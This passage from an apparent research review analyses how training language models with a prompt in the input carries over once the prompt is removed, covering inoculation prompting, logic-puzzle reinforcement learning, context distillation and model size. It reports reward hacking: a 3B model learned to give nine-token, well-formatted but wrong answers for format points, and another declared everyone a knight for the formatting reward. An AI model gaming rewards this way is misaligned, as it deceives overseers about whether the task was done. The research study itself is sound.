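Prompts that elicit a behaviour strongly also tend to describe it more clearly, which could explain a correlation across prompts. Tan and colleagues avoided this problem by changing how the model responded to a prompt without changing the prompt's wording. They first trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to answer in capitals when its system prompt was "You are Alice." and in Spanish when it was "You are Bob." Prompts that relied on these associations worked as inoculations after this training but not before, and since their wording was the same, the difference must have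 come from the responses the model had learned.

During the experiment with capitalised Spanish answers, they also measured at intervals the probability the model assigned to ten fixed answers under a neutral prompt. When the training prompt asked for Spanish, capitalised English answers soon became highly probable, while the probability of ordinary Spanish answers rose briefly and then levelled off. The toy model behaves similarly, because training does little to strengthen a trait that the prompt already supplies.

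*Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) expresses this idea mathematically. It defines the prompt's boost to an answer as log π(y | c, x) − log π(y | x), measured before training, and subtracts this boost from what training would otherwise have to teach. Suppose an answer appears half of the time in the training data, and before training the model gives it 1 per cent of the time without the prompt and 40 per cent with it. Without the prompt, training has to raise the answer's log-probability by ln(0.50/0.01), or 3.91. With the prompt, training has to raise it by only ln(0.50/0.40), or 0.22, because the prompt has already added the other 3.69.

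The adapters that Riché and colleagues used in place of prompts seem to work similarly. In most of their experiments, attaching an adapter that already carried the unwanted trait lowered the model's loss at the start of training, so the model had less to learn about that trait from the data. They suggest that the trait may also disappear later because whatever the model still learns about it builds on the adapter, and so stops working when they remove the adapter. This corresponds to learning that goes into b in the toy model.

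Wichers and colleagues also estimated k directly. They finetuned GPT-4.1 mini on answers that combined two traits, either playfulness with brevity or empathy with playfulness, with a training prompt that asked for one of the two. They scored eight traits from 0 to 100 with and without that request. Across 32 comparisons, k was consistently close to 1, and slightly lower for large effects. When the prompt asked for brevity, the model learned to be playful but not brief. When it asked for playfulness, the model learned neither playfulness nor empathy, probably because playful answers are often warm.

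If k is near 1, almost everything the model learns with the prompt also appears without it, and inoculation works mainly because the model learns little of the trait. Another view is that the model learns the behaviour but ties it to the prompt. Both can happen, and the models that Dubiński and colleagues trained on the Hitler data clearly tied a persona to their prompt.

On this reasoning, the puzzle solver was a good candidate for carry-over. The scoring rules did not make Zhang and colleagues' untrained model more accurate, so nearly all of its later improvement had to come from changes in its weights. Its accuracies imply a k of about 0.98. The same calculation gives about 0.7 for their 3-billion-parameter model, if the rules did not help that model before training either. When elicitation strength is low, the model has more to learn, but it may still lose what it learns when the prompt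 is removed.

### Better samples

In reinforcement learning, a training prompt can also improve the answers that the model learns from. Zhang and colleagues explain their results this way, arguing that the rules helped the model find good answers early on and that training then amplified this advantage.

An experiment without training prompts shows the importance of sampling most clearly. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) rewarded models for producing one particular film quotation, with no credit for near misses. Qwen2-7B's rate of producing it rose from 3.5 to 99.9 per cent. Qwen3-1.7B's rate rose from 0.5 to only 10 per cent, and Qwen3-8B, which never produced the quotation at the start, never learned it. When the researchers first used supervised finetuning to raise the 1.7B model's rate to 14 per cent, reinforcement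 learning then raised it to 98.7 per cent.

A more informative reward can make up for a low starting rate. When Clay and colleagues gave partial credit for similar wording, the original 1.7B model reached nearly 50 per cent. On a single competition maths problem, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct improved from 4 to 10 per cent when only the final answer counted, and to 92 per cent when each correct step earned credit. Qwen2-7B started at about the same rate on the quotation and learned it almost perfectly without partial credit, so no single starting rate separates success from failure.

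Better samples can't explain carry-over by themselves, because GRPO learns from them with the prompt still in the input. They can make the model learn more with the prompt, but the overlap between the gradients still determines how much of this it keeps without the prompt. A developer gains from training with the prompt only if

carry-over × improvement with the prompt > improvement from ordinary training

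The 7B puzzle solver improved by about 56 points with the rules and 41 from ordinary training. It therefore needed a carry-over of at least 0.73 to beat ordinary training, and it had about 0.98. With the 3B model's carry-over of about 0.7, it would have ended slightly below the ordinary model.

Supervised experiments are the clearest evidence that the prompt does more than improve the samples. In the inoculation experiments, the training answers were the same under every prompt, yet changing the prompt greatly changed how the model later behaved without it. The maths experiment by Qu and colleagues supports the same point within reinforcement learning. An instruction improved the model's guided samples but made its unguided results worse, and both should have improved if better samples were all that mattered.

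The gradient calculation also implies that an update made without the prompt should affect the prompted answers, because the inner product of the two gradients is the same in either order. This doesn't depend on sampling. Zhang and colleagues' ordinary 7B model fits this. It never saw the rules in training but did slightly better when tested with them than without them, so its whole improvement carried over to the prompted condition.

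Fully separating the two effects would take four finetuning runs on stored answers. Half of the answers would come from a model that had the rules and half from one that did not. Two runs would train on each half, one with the rules in the input and one without. Changing the source of the answers would show the effect of better samples, and changing the input would show the effect of carry-over.

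### Exploration in the puzzle experiment

Zhang and colleagues rely mainly on pass@k, the share of questions that a model answers correctly at least once in k attempts. With groups of eight answers, pass@8 is roughly the share of groups that contain a success. The model trained with the rules had higher pass@4 and pass@8 scores after 140 steps than the ordinary model after 280. The ordinary model's scores hardly improved in the second half of training. On the maths benchmark MATH500, its pass@8 levelled off after about 80 steps.

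A prompt can improve pass@8 without improving average accuracy. If a model solves one puzzle 20 per cent of the time and never solves another, its average accuracy is 10 per cent and its average pass@8 is 42 per cent. If it solves both 10 per cent of the time, its average accuracy is the same but its pass@8 is 57 per cent. The rules could therefore have helped the untrained model find more puzzles it could learn from without making it more accurate. Zhang and colleagues think an early advantage of this kind started the improvement.

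However, the paper's usual validation leaves the rules out of the prompt. These pass@k scores therefore include whatever has already carried over, so the later curves fit both explanations. The share of correct answers on the training puzzles tests the sampling explanation more directly, since the model wrote those answers with the rules in its prompt. This share was consistently higher than in ordinary training. After the first few updates, though, a model that has learned more will also sample more correct answers, so the curve can't show whether the learning or the better sampling came first.

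Entropy measures how widely a model spreads probability over possible next tokens. The model with the rules started with lower entropy than the ordinary one, so the rules affected its answers from the beginning even though they did not raise its accuracy. The ordinary model's entropy then fell faster and was the lower of the two for the rest of training. Zhang and colleagues take this to mean that the rules first directed the search and later kept it from narrowing too soon. They give an example of such narrowing from early in ordinary training, when the model looked at one statement in a five-person puzzle and declared everybody a knight. The answer was wrong but still earned the point for correct formatting.

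To test whether entropy alone could explain the benefit, they raised the sampling temperature in ordinary training from 1 to 1.2. This makes the probabilities of possible next tokens more even, so that 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05, for example, become about 0.74, 0.18 and 0.07. Entropy rose to about the level seen with the rules, but accuracy did not reliably improve, so more random answers alone are not enough. The result leaves open whether the rules helped by producing better answers or by changing what the model learned from its answers.

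The effect of reward density is similarly hard to interpret. Zhang and colleagues compared the full scoring scheme with a simpler one for correctness and format, and with a plain right-or-wrong reward. Both ordinary training and training with the rules worked better when the reward was more detailed. If the rules helped mainly by making rare successes easier to find, they might be expected to help most with the plain reward, where such successes are the only source of information. But making the reward more detailed also made its description more detailed, so the experiment changed two things at once.

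### Incomplete and misleading rules

Zhang and colleagues also trained models with incomplete or misleading rules. The incomplete rules described only the scores for correctness. The misleading rules listed every kind of answer but reversed the scores, so wrong answers appeared to earn points. The actual reward stayed the same. Accurate rules gave the best final accuracy, followed by the misleading rules, the incomplete rules and ordinary training.

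The misleading rules lowered accuracy at first and made training unstable. This fits the sampling explanation, because a model that follows those rules will look for wrong answers. It is harder to explain why the model later overtook those trained with incomplete rules or none. Repeated runs were similarly unstable before they improved, so the recovery does not seem to be due to chance. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the model learned to discount or reverse the scores while still benefiting from the full description of the possible outcomes.

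The toy model offers another explanation for part of this. A prompt that discourages correct answers leaves more to learn, and if the model learns to answer correctly anyway, much of that learning should remain when the prompt is removed. But the toy model also predicts that the misleading rules should leave more learning behind than accurate rules that had no effect at first, and the accurate rules actually worked better. Neither explanation accounts for the whole ranking. Training with irrelevant text of the same length would help show whether the content of the misleading rules mattered.

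Zhang and colleagues also looked at the final model's attention, the weights that determine how much each earlier token contributes when the model computes the next one. As the model trained with accurate rules began its answer, it gave considerable weight to words in the rules such as "correct", "score", "format" and "exactly", so it had not learned to disregard the rules. After training with the misleading rules, the pattern was different, which they interpret as the model learning to ignore the misleading parts.

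Attention shows where a model takes information from, but not whether its answer would change without that information. Removing the rules lowered accuracy by only about 1 point, so a model can keep attending to its training prompt long after its accuracy has stopped depending much on it. The attention maps fit both explanations, because they come from the end of training and don't show how the rules changed the early samples or which updates carried over.

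## Whether size itself matters

In the first version of *MeRF*, Zhang and colleagues attributed the 3-billion-parameter model's failure to weak generalisation caused by the model's small size. Their 2026 version, published at the machine learning conference ICLR, omits that result and attributes success to generalisation alone.

The 1.5-billion-parameter model in that version had a negligible removal gap, and it had already learned to imitate the written reasoning of the far larger DeepSeek-R1. The table below lists the 3B result alongside the published ones.

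| Model | Net benefit of training with the rules (points) |
|---|---|
| 1.5B, distilled from DeepSeek-R1 | +3 |
| 3B instruct (first version only) | −7 |
| 7B base | +7 |
| 7B instruct | +12 |
| 7B long-context | +15 |
| 8B distilled | +7 |
| 14B instruct | +11 |

The net benefit does not rise steadily with size. It is slightly positive for the smallest model, negative for the next, and between 7 and 15 points for the rest, with no consistent trend by size. The three 7B models differ by up to 8 points, while doubling the size from 7B to 14B changed the benefit by 1 point. The 8-point spread is a little over two standard errors, so it could still be chance, but it suggests that a model's earlier training matters at least as much as its size in this range.

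The 1.5B result is weak evidence against any explanation in which a model needs more than 3 billion parameters to keep a trained behaviour after its prompt is removed. The model solved 17 per cent of the puzzles after training with the rules and 14 per cent after ordinary training, while random guessing would solve about 7 per cent. Most of the gain came from two-person puzzles, the easiest level, where accuracy rose from 29 to 43 per cent. Guessing would solve 25 per cent of those, so the model with ordinary training was barely better than chance even there.

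The 1.5B model's low accuracy does not fully explain why removing the rules made a negligible difference. The 3B model lost roughly a quarter of its accuracy when the rules were removed. The same proportional loss would have taken the 1.5B model from about 23 per cent to 17, and a 6-point drop would probably have been visible on 700 puzzles. The other possibility is that the 1.5B model learned little during training and so had little accuracy to lose.

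### How much chance could explain

The standard error of a difference between two accuracies p₁ and p₂, each measured on n puzzles, is

SE = √[ p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n ]

For the 3B model, the accuracies were 0.26 after ordinary training and 0.19 after training with the rules:

√(0.26 × 0.74/700 + 0.19 × 0.81/700) ≈ 0.022

The 3B model's difference of 0.07 is about three standard errors. For the 1.5B model, the same formula with 0.17 and 0.14 gives a standard error of 0.019, so its difference of 0.03 is about one and a half standard errors. If the two training methods were equally good and only the choice of puzzles varied, a difference as large as the 3B model's would occur less than once in 500 comparisons, and one as large as the 1.5B model's about once in eight.

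The formula treats the two tests as independent, but both models attempted the same puzzles. A puzzle that is hard for one is usually hard for the other, so the true errors are probably a little smaller.

The 3B model trained with the rules solved 53 fewer puzzles than its ordinary counterpart, and puzzles with three or four people accounted for 38 of that gap. The 400 puzzles with five or more people were less informative. The two models' scores on them differed by only 8, because both models failed nearly all of them.

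None of these calculations covers variation between training runs, and the published table has only one run for each setting. Suppose final accuracy varies between runs with identical settings by a standard deviation of 3 points. The difference between two runs then has a standard deviation of 3 × √2 = 4.2 points from training alone. Combining this with the 2.2-point standard error from testing gives √(4.2² + 2.2²) = 4.8 points, which reduces the 3B model's 7-point deficit from about three standard errors to about one and a half.

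The 3-point figure is an assumption, and small models can vary more than that. The 1.5B agents that Shi and colleagues trained on household tasks had a standard deviation of 9.4 points when tested without their skills. One of Tu and Tu's three 4B agents finished more than 11 points ahead of the other two. The 3B puzzle result is therefore good evidence about the two models that were trained, but much weaker evidence about 3B models in general.

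### A small model that failed with its prompt in place

There is independent evidence that training with a prompt can go wrong in a 3B model, but the failure is of a different kind. In *Prior Prompt Engineering for Reinforcement Fine-Tuning*, Taveekitworachai, Manakul and colleagues (2025) used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-7B, a base model, on maths problems. They compared five instructions placed before every training question: to think step by step, to plan, to write code, to recall relevant knowledge, or to list examples. They repeated part of the experiment on other models. Half of the reward was for the right answer and half for using the tags that the instruction asked for.

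The table gives average accuracy across three maths tests, a coding test and a test of graduate-level science questions.

| Model | Before training, no instruction (%) | Trained to think (%) | Trained to plan (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 31.85 | 24.51 | 13.23 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 40.62 | 46.99 | 45.57 |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 7.58 | 10.25 | 9.41 |

The 7B model improved with all five instructions, while the 3B model got worse with both it trained on. After training to plan, the 3B model scored zero on all three maths tests. Its answers to them averaged nine tokens, which leaves room for little besides the tags. Almost all of its average score comes from the coding test, where it still scored 59.1 per cent.

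Taveekitworachai and colleagues attribute this to reward hacking, because the model learned to earn the points for format but not the rest. GRPO makes it hard to recover from this. A well-formatted wrong answer earns 0.5 and a badly formatted one earns nothing, so using the tags raises the reward from the start of training. Once all eight answers to a question are well formatted but wrong, they all earn the same 0.5, and the model learns nothing more from that question.

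Low starting skill seems unlikely to explain the 3B model's result, because the model was not especially weak at the start. It solved 49 per cent of the problems in MATH-500, one of the maths tests, without an instruction and 35 per cent with the instruction to plan. Unless the training problems were much harder, it must have sampled plenty of correct answers early in training. There was only one training run, so bad luck is possible here too.

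Size does not separate the failures from the successes either. The 8B Llama model, which had started at 5 per cent on MATH-500, also ended up giving short, well-formatted answers that seldom solved anything. Taveekitworachai and colleagues therefore write of "smaller or weaker model families". They also trained Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a version of the 7B model specialised for programming. With the instruction to write code, its average rose by only 2 points, compared with 6 for the general 7B model. The two models have the same number of parameters but differ in their earlier training.

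Taveekitworachai and colleagues kept the training prompt in the input in all of these tests, so they measured Acc(c, c) but not Acc(c, ∅), and the 3B model's collapse is not a removal gap. Training had damaged the model, but a researcher who tested it only without its prompt could easily conclude that it had come to depend on the prompt.

### Distillation at several sizes

Context distillation is a fairer test of whether a small model can hold a behaviour, because it trains the model without the prompt. Such comparisons across model sizes go back to Askell and colleagues in 2021. More recently, Ye and colleagues and Wang and colleagues both distilled system prompts into Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters. Each model learned from a frozen copy of itself that was given the prompt.

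| Task and study | Model | Before, without c (%) | Before, with c (%) | After, without c (%) | Net benefit (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical questions, Ye and colleagues | 3B | 59.4 | 66.4 | 76.3 | 16.9 |
| | 8B | 68.4 | 72.2 | 76.7 | 8.3 |
| Offensive posts, Ye and colleagues | 3B | 30.7 | 69.5 | 83.1 | 52.4 |
| | 8B | 70.7 | 75.3 | 79.6 | 8.9 |
| Medical questions, Wang and colleagues | 3B | 60.0 | 73.2 | 74.8 | 14.8 |
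| | 8B | 65.8 | 79.2 | 77.1 | 11.3 |
| Offensive posts, Wang and colleagues | 3B | 60.8 | 74.1 | 73.8 | 13.0 |
| | 8B | 74.1 | 77.5 | 75.3 | 1.2 |

The smaller 3B model gained more in all four comparisons and finished within 4 points of the larger one each time. It had more room to improve because it started lower. Still, if it had lacked the capacity to absorb its prompt, it should have stayed well below its accuracy with the prompt, but it matched or passed that accuracy in every row.

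The gain of 52 points is probably misleading. Ye and colleagues measured 30.7 per cent for the untrained 3B model on offensive posts, whereas Wang and colleagues measured 60.8 per cent for the same model on nearly the same test. The scoring program may have failed to read many of the answers behind the lower score, and distillation would have corrected their format as well as the model's judgement. Wang and colleagues also gave the 3B and 8B models different prompts, each optimised for its model.

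There is also less to learn in choosing an answer to a medical question or labelling a post than in a method for solving logic puzzles. Maths is more like the puzzles. Ye and colleagues compared Qwen3 students with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters on maths, and all three improved after distillation from an 8B teacher with its list of general lessons in the prompt.

When the researchers instead put the 8B model's lessons directly into the smaller models' prompts, accuracy could fall below what those models achieved with no lessons. Ye and colleagues infer that such lessons may not transfer to a model that did not produce them. This suggests that size could matter because it affects how well a model uses a prompt, separately from how much the model can store. In plain prompted training, a small model that uses the lessons poorly will learn from worse samples, even though it could have learned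 the same advice from samples produced by a model that used them well.

The harm that Kaur and colleagues found when the teacher's prompt contained full solutions was also about equal in Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-8B.

### Larger students and returning prompts

Wang and colleagues ran one experiment to test the effect of student size. They kept Qwen3-8B as the teacher, used the offensive-post task, and trained Qwen3 students with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters. Restoring the prompt harmed the larger students more, and these students also gave fewer answers that were correct both with and without the prompt. Adding the anchoring term reduced the harm at every size.

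This is the reverse of a removal gap, but it is still relevant to the capacity view. If that view is right, a large model should behave the same with and without a prompt it has absorbed.

Wang and colleagues found that the larger students also wrote longer answers, averaging 80, 88 and 97 tokens. They conjecture that small differences between prompted and unprompted behaviour build up over a longer answer. If each token added the same small risk, going from 80 to 97 tokens would raise the harm by about a fifth, so a steeper rise would need another cause.

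The 8B student began as an exact copy of its teacher, while the 1.7B student began as a different and weaker model. The students therefore differed both in size and in how closely each matched its teacher, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of size. The Llama models all learned from copies of themselves, and they show no consistent trend with size. On medical questions, restoring the prompt made 15.7 per cent of the 3B model's correct answers wrong, compared with 10.8 per cent for the 8B model. On offensive posts, the rate was 4.8 per cent for the 3B model and 7.5 per cent for the 8B model.

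### Agents and inoculation

Three of the agent studies also trained two sizes with the same method, and their results point in three different directions.

| Training method | Models | Which size relied more on the training text? |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent skill library, household tasks (Shi and colleagues) | Qwen2.5, 1.5B and 7B | The smaller |
| Skills withdrawn in stages, online shop (*SKILL0*) | Qwen2.5 vision-language, 3B and 7B | Neither |
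| Imitation of records containing skill text (*SkillCore*) | Qwen3-8B and Qwen2.5-72B | The larger |

The household comparison is the most reliable of the three. The contrast between the first two rows again suggests that how much a small model relies on its prompt depends a good deal on whether training ever removes it.

Inoculation prompting adds evidence from much larger models. It worked on models with 2 billion and 32 billion parameters, and on GPT-4.1, whose size OpenAI has not published. If these models kept whatever behaviour a training prompt brought out, even once the prompt was removed, the method should have failed.

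The cases where inoculation failed show no pattern by model size either. Riché and colleagues found failures at 7, 27 and 70 billion parameters, each time with a prompt that the model could not or would not follow. These experiments differ in model family, and often in training data, so they cannot show whether inoculation gets stronger or weaker as models grow. But they make it unlikely that greater size alone weakens the link between a behaviour and its prompt.

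### Why size could work in either direction

A larger model might represent a question in much the same way with or without a prompt before it, in which case an update made with the prompt would carry over more fully to the unprompted model. Wang and colleagues measured this similarity in Qwen3-4B on 16 games of Sokoban, using the same answer with and without the list of advice in the input. Before training, the model's hidden states in the two cases diverged from the middle layers onward. Distillation narrowed the difference, and anchoring kept the similarity above roughly 0.997 in every layer. Repeating the measurement on models of several sizes before this training would take little compute, and would test whether larger models start with more similar hidden states in the two cases.

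A larger model usually follows instructions better, so a prompt that asks for the behaviour may leave less for training to add. A larger model may also learn a conditional rule more easily, such as cheating only when a hint is present.

The two-logit toy model can combine these effects. The table below uses the same unprompted starting logit of −2 and the same stopping point of 95 per cent. Half of the learning goes to the unprompted logit in the small model, and nine tenths goes to it in the large one. These numbers and the initial effects of the prompts are invented.

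| Training prompt | Model | Initial effect of the prompt (logits) | Final probability without the prompt (%) | Removal gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has no effect at first | Small | 0 | 62 | 33 |
| Has no effect at first | Large | 0 | 92 | 3 |
| Asks for the behaviour | Small | +1 | 50 | 45 |
| Asks for the behaviour | Large | +4 | 25 | 70 |

The large model keeps far more of the behaviour than the small one when the prompt has no effect at first. When the large model obeys the prompt well from the start, it keeps less than the small one, even though more of each update carries over. Size could therefore reduce the removal gap for the puzzle rules and increase it for an inoculation prompt, even in the same models. Anybody who looks for a single trend with size across different kinds of prompt may find none, or may find one that depends on which prompts were chosen.

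### An experiment that would separate size from the rest

In almost every comparison so far, models of different sizes have also differed in family, earlier training, starting skill, or the strength of the teacher. A better experiment would train models of several sizes on the logic puzzles, all from one family and with the same kind of earlier training, for example the instruct versions of Qwen2.5 with 1.5, 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters.

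Starting skill rose with size in Zhang and colleagues' instruct models, so the effects of the two need to be separated. The researchers could first train one set of models to imitate worked solutions, without the scoring rules, until each model solved 30 per cent of new puzzles. They would also train a second set without this preparation. If the difference between sizes appears only in the second set, starting skill is the cause.

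Two training prompts would cover both halves of the toy table. One would give the scoring rules, which did not help the untrained 7B model. The other would ask for very short answers, with a small reward for brevity. Before reinforcement learning, the researchers would test every model with and without each prompt to measure how strongly each prompt elicits the behaviour.

For each prompt and model size, the researchers would then train some models with the prompt, some without it, and some with it in half of the questions. The reward would be the same for all three groups. The researchers would test every trained model with and without the prompt, recording answer length as well as accuracy.

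The test itself can be large, because a program generates the puzzles. With 7,000 of them, the choice of puzzles adds less than 1 point of error to a net benefit. Training runs are the expensive part. If runs with identical settings have a standard deviation of s points, and there are n runs for each setting, the difference in net benefit between two sizes has a standard error of about

2s/√n

With five runs and s = 3, the standard error is 2.7 points. The 19-point difference that Zhang and colleagues found between their 3B and 7B models, from −7 to +12, would be unmistakable. Even with s = 9, close to the variation in the small household agents, the standard error would be 8 points and the difference would still be clear. Four sizes, three ways of training and five runs of each make 60 runs per prompt, or 120 in all, not counting the models without preparation.

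The three views predict different results from models that start with equal skill:

| View | Removal gap in accuracy, scoring rules | Removal gap in brevity, request for short answers | Prompt in half of the questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger models absorb the prompt | Shrinks as size grows | Shrinks as size grows | Helps small models most |
| Behaviour stays tied to its prompt | Small at every size, because the rest of the prompt still asks for a solution | Large at every size, and largest where the prompt was most effective before training | Closes the gap, because the model has now practised without the prompt |
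| Removal has to be trained for | No dependable relation to size, and possibly large differences between runs | The same | Closes the gap at every size |

The brevity column separates the second view from the third, but the last column does not. Only the second view predicts that researchers can identify which models will lose the habit by measuring elicitation strength in advance. A removal gap in accuracy that shrank steadily from 1.5B to 14B would strongly support the capacity view, but nobody has yet published such a series.

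A smaller version of the experiment, using only the 3B model, could test the result that began the dispute. Researchers would prepare the model until it solved 13 per cent of the puzzles, the rate at which the 7B model started. They would then train it five times with the scoring rules and five times without. If the net benefit stayed near −7 points, size would be a much better explanation than it is now. If it rose to around +12, the original failure probably came from how little the 3B model could do when its training began.
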